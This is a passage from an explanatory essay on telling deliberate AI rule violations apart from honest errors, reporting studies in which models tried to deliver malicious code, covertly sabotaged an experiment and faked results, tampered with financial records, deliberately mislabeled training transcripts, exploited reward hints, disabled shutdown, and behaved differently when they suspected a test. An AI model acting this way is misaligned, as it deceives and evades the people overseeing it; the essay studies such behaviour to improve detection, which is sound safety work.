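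Confusion about the facts explains only part of this. When the researchers asked separately, Mythos 5 usually said, after about four clarifications, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues also identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such a file. Careless reasoning should sometimes have favored the conclusion that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task.

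They then tested eight models on 100 simulated challenges, with between two and five runs of each challenge per model in the main results.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
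| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Some of the runs without a delivered attack are less reassuring given why the models stopped. Mythos 5 often gave up because it couldn't open an email account or get past a website's check for robots. A developer who counted only delivered attacks might mistake the other 40% of its runs for restraint, or conclude that it switched between good and bad behavior at random, when much of the variation came from whether an attack was feasible. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but it also mostly cited obstacles, so it might attack if the task were easier.

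The low rates for newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because those models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better training and how much from this awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation. If awareness is the main explanation, the newer models' behavior may depend on cues that they are being tested, and tests like these would miss what they do without those cues.

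### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

Anthropic's case studies from the same summer cover other kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for scenarios in which models misbehave. In the sabotage and fraud studies, they then ran each model 20 times per scenario. The misconduct rates therefore apply to scenarios chosen because they elicit misconduct.

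In one scenario, managers at a research laboratory have overruled an AI agent's objection to an experiment on another model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid this from the team. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported success. It reasoned that openly canceling the job would alert people who would restart it, so "the key, then, is to intervene subtly". It admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly whether anyone had changed anything.

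Gemini sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs (55%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. Across the other 11 models, Lynch and colleagues found only one covert intervention in 220 runs, by Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Gemini's rate of covert sabotage was similar whether it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested (7 of 12 runs) or didn't (4 of 8). These samples are too small to rule out a moderate effect, but they show no sign that Gemini behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

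Gemini's methods varied more than its purpose. It edited configuration files in some runs, rewrote code in others, and sometimes invented the expected results. The errors would look inconsistent if researchers recorded the method but consistent if they recorded the outcome, as with the agent that made its log unreadable in four different ways.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was less consistent when it worked for a fictional company founder who was hiding a payment to himself from investors. It tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In one run it recognized the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. In another it sent the notice, found more evidence, and then disobeyed the founder by warning the investors. This behavior is hard to explain by one fixed aim, whether to stay loyal to the founder or to expose the fraud. The model may have been reacting to whichever documents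 it happened to read first, but the rates alone can't confirm that.

The most informative experiment on mistakes and motives had Claude models grade 18 transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The graders had to say whether the other model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. Lynch and colleagues changed only the sentence about how developers would use the labels. When a "non-compliant" label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When a "compliant" label would instead be used to discourage the behavior in the transcript, it did so in 3.3%. For Claude Mythos Preview, the error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

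Honest grading errors should be about equally common whichever way developers use the labels. To a developer who saw only the labels, this deliberate mislabeling would have looked like carelessness. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a violation that passes for a mistake. But the false labels were common and depended on a stated consequence, so they fit the pattern of triggered violations. They also required no deep commitment. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview mislabeled only 6.7% of the transcripts and gave no valid label in 75.6% of attempts, mostly because it refused. The low rates for other companies' models, such as 11.1% for GPT-5.5 under the first wording, may partly reflect the choice of transcripts, since the researchers picked moral issues that Claude models tend to care about.

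### The search for a random choice

Järviniemi and colleagues quote no reasoning in which a model decides at random whether to break a rule, and Lynch and colleagues quote none from their main cases of sabotage, fraud and false labels. The quoted reasoning consists of arguments that a target is fake, that an action is justified, or that open resistance would fail.

This is weak evidence that random violations don't happen. The quoted passages are a small selection, often chosen by the researchers for their clarity. Grading models sorted the sabotage runs into categories such as covert sabotage, disclosed intervention and refusal, none of which would single out a decision made by chance. Lynch and colleagues have published all 500 transcripts from the sabotage and fraud scenarios, so others could search them for such decisions. Only a few researchers can read the unredacted records of the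 AISI incident.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged and found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This search could find a model that had broken into a real system, but it wasn't designed to detect whether a model had randomized when it misbehaved.

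A model may also leave its real reason out of its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, the lack of a stated decision to randomize will be even weaker evidence that a model didn't deliberately do so.

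### Scheming, malfunction and cases in between

Researchers rarely have repeated runs of incidents outside the laboratory, so they have to classify each incident from a single record. *Scheming in the wild* examined more than 183,000 transcripts that people shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. It classifies conduct as "scheming" if it is both misaligned and covert, and as "scheming-related" if it is only one of the two. For example, an agent that deletes files against its user's wishes would be "scheming-related" if it told the user, and "scheming" if it misled the user in order to delete them.

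The study found 698 incidents that scored at least 5 out of 9 for strength of evidence. That total includes both groups, so it isn't a count of schemers. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, which suggests growing interest in the topic doesn't explain the whole increase.

This classification distinguishes scheming from malfunction mainly by concealment. The mildest category, a single action against the user's intentions, could include an accidental error. A deliberate violation that passes for an accident might be put there too, because it leaves no lie or hidden step for anyone to notice. It might also never enter the data, since the method depends on a user finding the conduct strange enough to post.

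The AISI incident is also hard to classify as scheming, though it was clearly a violation. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer, but it was pursuing the goal AISI had given it, and its written reasoning shows no plan to hide the attack from the testers.

A single incident could also combine a malfunction with scheming. Suppose an agent misreads a routine instruction as permission to turn off part of its monitoring, and later denies doing so. The misreading would be a mistake, but the denial looks more like concealment. A model can also be wrong about its own earlier actions, however. Rerunning the task from just before the denial, with and without a reason to hide the change, could help show whether the model was concealing what it did or was mistaken about it.

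## How to read a high share of variance, and which tests would add to it

Suppose researchers rerun a model's tasks many times and find that variance makes up most of its error. How much this should change their opinion of the model depends on what they believed beforehand and how often each kind of model would produce this result. The numbers in this example are invented to show the method.

The researchers consider four possibilities: the model is harmless and all its errors are slips, it pursues a wrong aim in every run, it randomizes its violations, or it behaves well in every test and breaks rules only in real use. They give each possibility a prior (its probability before they see the result) and estimate how likely a high variance share would be if that possibility were true. They then apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the two numbers for each possibility and rescaling the products to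 add up to 100%.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of a high variance share | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | 0.90 | 0.8100 | 94.1% |
| Wrong aim in every run | 5% | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 0.6% |
| Randomized violations | 1% | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 1.1% |
| Good behavior only in tests | 4% | 0.90 | 0.0360 | 4.2% |

The result makes it almost nine times less likely that the model pursues a wrong aim in every run, but hardly changes the probability of the other three possibilities. The total probability that something is wrong with the model falls from 10% to 5.9%, and most of that 5.9% is the probability that the model behaves well only in tests. Randomized violations become very slightly more likely, because rare errors give a share of variance close to 1 whatever causes them.

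A model that behaves well only in tests makes only unintended errors there, the same ones a harmless model of equal ability would make. Both models therefore have a 0.90 chance of showing a high share of variance. That result can't distinguish them, so the odds between them stay at 22.5 to 1 however many sets of tasks the researchers run.

Training can produce this kind of model without anyone intending it. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that appears after developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad example. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies "can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers". The remedy then seems to have worked if the triggers never come up in testing, but if they come up occasionally and testers don't notice them, the misbehavior looks like noise. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* argues that when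 a model misbehaves in some percentage of runs, subtle cues in the prompt may be switching it between two modes.

### Other inputs

Readers who dislike these numbers can substitute their own. This table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Harmless | Wrong aim in every run | Randomized violations | Good behavior only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 4.2% |
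| The variance share turns out low | 64.5% | 32.3% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Priors of 50%, 10%, 10% and 30% | 54.5% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 32.7% |
| Honest slips give a high share only half the time | 92.9% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| A wrong aim gives a high share 60% of the time | 91.5% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

The researchers would learn more from a low share than from a high one. A low share would raise the probability of a wrong aim in every run from 5% to 32%, although a harmless model that never learned some facts would still be twice as likely as a model with a wrong aim.

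A high share of variance should barely reassure someone who already feared that models behave well only in tests. With the more suspicious priors, it lowers the total probability of trouble from 50% to 45%.

The last row matters because the 0.10 in the first table is a guess about both how models behave and how researchers measure them. A wrong aim can produce scattered errors if the researchers record the method instead of the outcome, or if the aim affects only an occasional run. The more often wrong aims produce scattered errors, the weaker a high share of variance is as evidence against a wrong aim.

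### What a further test has to achieve

After the first update, the odds against randomized violations are about 90 to 1. To bring the odds to even, the researchers would need a test result about 90 times as probable under randomized violations as under the other possibilities combined. The variance share can't provide this, so they have to look at something besides the score.

Many alarming actions have ordinary causes. UK AISI notes that a model may delete important material because of conflicting instructions or a misunderstanding. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, collects ten alarming cases in which investigators found a benign explanation. The cases were chosen to make that point, so they can't be used to estimate how often alarms are false.

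The table shows what four further tests would be expected to find.

| Test | Slips | Randomized violations | Good behavior only in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the errors share a direction? | Sometimes | Usually | Only slips to examine |
| Do they rise with what the system could gain? | Seldom | Probably | Only slips, unless the test passes for real use |
| Do they change with signs of observation? | Seldom | No | Yes, if the model believes the signs |
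| Do they vanish when the task gets easier or lost context returns? | Often | Seldom | Only slips, which often vanish |

### Do the errors share a direction?

Errors that serve an aim should tend to push the same way. Suppose developers collect 40 errors by the database agent and sort them into four types, one of which is destroying records of the agent's own actions. If all four types were equally likely, about ten errors would fall into each. The developers instead find 28 destroyed records and 4 errors of each other type. The chi-square statistic measures how far these counts are from the expected ones:

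χ² = (28 − 10)²/10 + 3 × (4 − 10)²/10 = 32.4 + 10.8 = 43.2

Four types give three degrees of freedom, because the total and any three counts determine the fourth. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time and reach 43.2 or more about two times in a billion.

The test rejects the hypothesis that the four types are equally likely, but it doesn't rule out honest error, because honest errors can share a direction too. For example, an agent that has learned to treat files with dates in their names as temporary will destroy a lot of logs. If half of a trusted agent's errors on the same databases destroy logs, the expected counts become 20, 6.7, 6.7 and 6.7, the statistic falls to 6.4, and the result is no longer significant.

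So the test needs a comparison system, and a good one is hard to find. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors become more alike as models grow. This makes another honest model a better comparison, but also more likely to have the same fault as the model being tested.

A stronger version of the test reverses the direction in which the model has an incentive to err and checks whether its errors reverse too. Lynch and colleagues did this in an experiment where Claude models graded transcripts, and most of the false labels disappeared when the incentive changed.

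OpenAI built such a reversal into training. Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the graders used in training reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while EU law requires ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on the opposite facts. Their measure is

grader gap = share of list comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

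In an invented example, a model that simply prefers list comprehensions might use them 70% of the time in both copies, for a gap of 0. One that followed the grader might use them 80% of the time in the first copy and 30% in the second, for a gap of 50 points. When OpenAI applied the method to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused training run, the model increasingly sided with the grader.

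The weak point is that someone has to guess the model's aim first. OpenAI knew it was looking for an interest in reward, but a developer who can't guess the aim has no obvious direction to reverse.

### Do the errors rise with the gain?

Auditors have long used the fraud triangle, a model in which fraud requires pressure, opportunity and a rationalization. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts it to AI agents. Evaluators can test the effect of pressure by changing what the system could gain or lose, and the effect of opportunity by changing the signs that it is being observed.

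Hopman, Elstner and colleagues varied both in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*. In one setup, Google's Gemini 3 Pro prepared an analysis that bore on its own future, and it schemed in 59% of runs when its weights would otherwise be deleted. The rate was 3% when the threat was only replacement, 7% when its analysis was just one input among many, and 1% when every incentive was set low. There is no obvious reason for slips to vary with the stakes like this. But the model's instructions included an extra passage that made scheming common. Elstner reports that passages taken from real products rarely had this effect, while passages written to provoke scheming often did.

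The gain can simply be less work. In a case study from *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add a type checker, a program that looks for a certain kind of coding mistake, to a software library. The library already contained many such mistakes, which blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of runs, it got around the block instead of fixing the mistakes. It did this less and less often as the researchers reduced the number of mistakes. When the researchers asked it about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the mistakes unfixed, so it apparently knew what it was supposed to do.

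The researchers then looked for signs that the model was hiding this. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrower review after taking the shortcut. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. They warned that the model might have recognized the test or misunderstood the choice.

A model can also respond to an incentive for an innocent reason. DeepSeek R1 scored lower on a mathematics test when documents in its files described what would happen if it scored too well. According to the post that reports this result, R1 often read the documents as an instruction to do badly, so the lower score may not reflect self-interest. *Propensity Inference*, a study from UK AISI by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), offers a partial remedy. It measures the effect of twelve changes to a model's surroundings,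 only six of which would matter to a strategic system. If errors respond just as strongly to the other six, a response to incentives is weaker evidence of strategy.

A perfect randomizer could pass this test, because an agent at equilibrium in the one-task inspection game would not violate more often when it had more to gain. The test should still work on systems that randomize as badly as the models Foster studied, which reacted strongly to the size of their own prize.

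### Do the errors change with signs of observation?

To test most directly whether a model behaves well only when someone is watching, developers give it the same task with and without signs of monitoring, assign the signs at random, and compare the error rates. Like any comparison of two conditions, this can detect misbehavior triggered by one of them, but not misbehavior that the model randomizes at the same rate in both.

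*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a test of three versions of OpenAI's o3. The prompt gave an instruction but hinted that a different answer, an odd number, would earn a higher reward. The version from late in training often followed the hint when the field was named "reward", and increasingly when it was named "score" or "grade", but not when it was named "cost" or "loss". It even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is extremely hard to read. Simple confusion doesn't explain such selective errors.

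The researchers then told the model that a certain percentage of answers would be checked. It became somewhat more careful as the percentage rose, but still sometimes followed the hint when a check was almost certain. It also did so when the prompt promised that a human would read its reasoning after any breach. In one of those runs, it reasoned that the warning was there to scare it and "there is no actual human review". Purposeful errors changed little under observation here, so an error rate that stays flat when a model is watched doesn't prove that the errors are accidental.

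The experiment also didn't settle what the model was trying to achieve, and the post's author wrote of the model that "we can't tell what it is". A commenter argued that a coherent schemer would avoid such a blatant trick because it would expose the schemer for little gain. The author replied that nobody retrains a model heavily over a toy puzzle, so a schemer might correctly see no risk.

Evaluation awareness weakens the comparison further. Suppose a model deliberately breaks a rule in half of the runs in which it believes nobody is checking, and breaks it by accident in another 5% of runs, whether or not it thinks it is being checked. If the model always believed the cues about whether it was observed, a dozen observed runs and a dozen apparently unobserved ones would probably reveal the difference. But if it suspects a test in 96% of the apparently unobserved runs, it deliberately breaks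 the rule in only 2% of them. The developers must then distinguish a total violation rate of 7% from one of 5%, which takes about 1,700 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* mentions Gemini models that recognized a test for a particular bad action and took that action on purpose, apparently because they thought the test called for it. In other experiments, awareness made little difference. *Why did my model do that* asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority. The model disclosed the problem about equally often whether or not it had mentioned that this might be a test.

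Testers can make a model less likely to suspect a test by using real work. Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, placed opportunities for misconduct among coding tasks in Google's own alignment research code. Gemini models rarely suspected that they were being tested. They sometimes schemed when the prompt encouraged agency or supplied a hidden goal, but not otherwise.

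The measuring tools also fail. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* describes a case in which OpenAI's o1 appeared to scheme, and the author nearly built on the result. The detector had scored an empty file as a covert violation on a turn when the model had only read something.

### Do the errors vanish when the task gets easier?

The LessWrong post that divides incoherent errors into three failure modes proposes a sequence of experiments. Researchers first take a failed run and repeat the safety information just before the harmful step. If the model now behaves well, it had probably lost track of that information. If it still fails, they give it a way to ask for more information before acting. If the model asks and then avoids the harm, it had lacked information about the danger. Failures that persist after both changes may come from a fault in the model's values.

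The post's author hasn't run these experiments but expects few failures to persist in them, and some published cases fit that expectation. When Kimi K2 Thinking had to improve a prompt for solving mathematics problems, it often copied the answers to the practice problems into the prompt. It stopped when the software made it write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. In another case, models solving mathematics problems disabled their shutdown mechanism, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority.

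But deliberate violations can respond to the same treatment. Kimi took fewer shortcuts as the repair work shrank, even though the shortcuts were intentional. A safety reminder is also a sign to the model that somebody cares about its answer and may be observing it. Researchers who keep editing a prompt will usually find some edit that stops the behavior, but they learn little from it unless they predicted which edit would work.

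One cause can also mask the effect of another. In the investor email, Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files cut this to 35%, and removing several concerns together cut it to about 3%. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once the other concerns were gone, but changed nothing on its own, so a researcher who tested only the country would have missed its effect.

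### Estimating failures too rare to see

All four tests need errors to examine. When errors are rare, developers can try to estimate how often they occur without waiting for them.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a single query produces a given bad output. They do this for several hundred queries and look at the largest probabilities, since most of the danger comes from the worst queries. As the number of queries grows, the negative logarithm of the largest probability tends to follow a power law. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values.

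Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time for dangerous chemical and biological information. Other forecasts covered how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no test prompt had made the bad answer more likely than not.

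Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, study a single query instead. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful outputs from this version, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to write each one. If the altered model writes a harmful answer in one run out of ten, and the original is a thousand times less likely to write each of those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer runs than plain sampling, and can estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 runs.

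Researchers have also mixed a model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measured how often the mixtures comply with harmful requests, and extrapolated the trend to estimate the original model's rate. For Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. Goodfire's *Model diff amplification* exaggerates the difference between a model before and after a training update so that one-in-a-million behaviors show up sooner.

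None of these trials involved a model that was choosing when to misbehave, and the results may not carry over to one that does. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source. If a violation depends on a cue that no test query contains, its probability is near zero on all of them, and extrapolating from them would miss it. Angell and colleagues' method requires the altered model to misbehave in the same ways as the original, and they acknowledge that a strong misaligned system could produce harm that their automated judge misses. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on single answers from small models that don't reason before replying.

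The forecasts should be more reliable for a violation that really does occur at random, at a fixed rate on every task. But the estimate would then combine violations with slips, so the developers would learn how often to expect trouble but not whether to expect a violation or a slip.

The research group ARC has considered the harder case, in which a model behaves well in training and badly in deployment. It proposes choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every possible real situation at least a tiny probability, then estimating how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. Searching for a bad input may be hopeless, for example if the model acts only on a secret code that nobody can guess, so ARC also tries to calculate the probability from the statistics of the model's internal activity, without finding an example. So far it has tested this on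 models with at most four layers and one-token outputs, and methods that search for examples did better.

### Evidence from reasoning and internals

*Model Incrimination* recommends reading a model's written reasoning for hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the model's environment. The paper uses this procedure to conclude that frontier models exploit flaws in their scoring strategically, while weaker models do not.

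A model's stated reasons are poor evidence by themselves. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons at once for warning investors, and the ethical content had the largest effect even though it wasn't the reason the model cited most. In thousands of automated investigations, Anthropic edits prompts and measures how behavior changes. It treats the written explanation of each behavior as a lead and uses the measured changes to grade tools that read a model's internal activity.

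Such a tool could in principle supply the missing evidence. If a detector flagged 90% of models with randomized violations and 1% of all others, a flag would raise the probability that a model's violations were randomized from 1.1% to about 50%. But nobody can establish those two rates without known cases. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that researchers can't check whether a detector works on strategic deception because they lack examples they can be reasonably confident are genuine.

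Researchers make up for this by building models with hidden aims. Anthropic describes one that exploits biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model did not reveal its aim when testers could only question it, without access to its internals. Anthropic found an internal feature that might have helped the testers, but ran no blind audit, so it doesn't know whether auditors would have recognized the aim from that feature.

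Success with a purpose-built model may also overstate what auditors can do. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) finds that training on a narrow topic changes a model's internal activity so strongly that the topic can show up in that activity even while the model reads random text. An aim that developed gradually over ordinary training might leave much fainter traces.

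### Adding the evidence together

No decisive test is available, so investigators have to combine several weak ones. Suppose three results are each five times as likely under randomized violations as under the other possibilities. If the results are independent, together they are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 times as likely, which raises the probability of randomized violations from 1.1% to 58%. If all three share a flaw, such as a comparison model that makes different honest mistakes, they may provide little more evidence than one result, which would raise the probability only to about 5%.

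The same holds for results that point toward innocence. *Why did my model do that* first attributed a case of apparent deception by o3 to confusion. After others objected, one author replied that confusion fitted all the evidence so far but was "far from conclusive". Three tests that find nothing provide little reassurance if the model recognized all three as tests.
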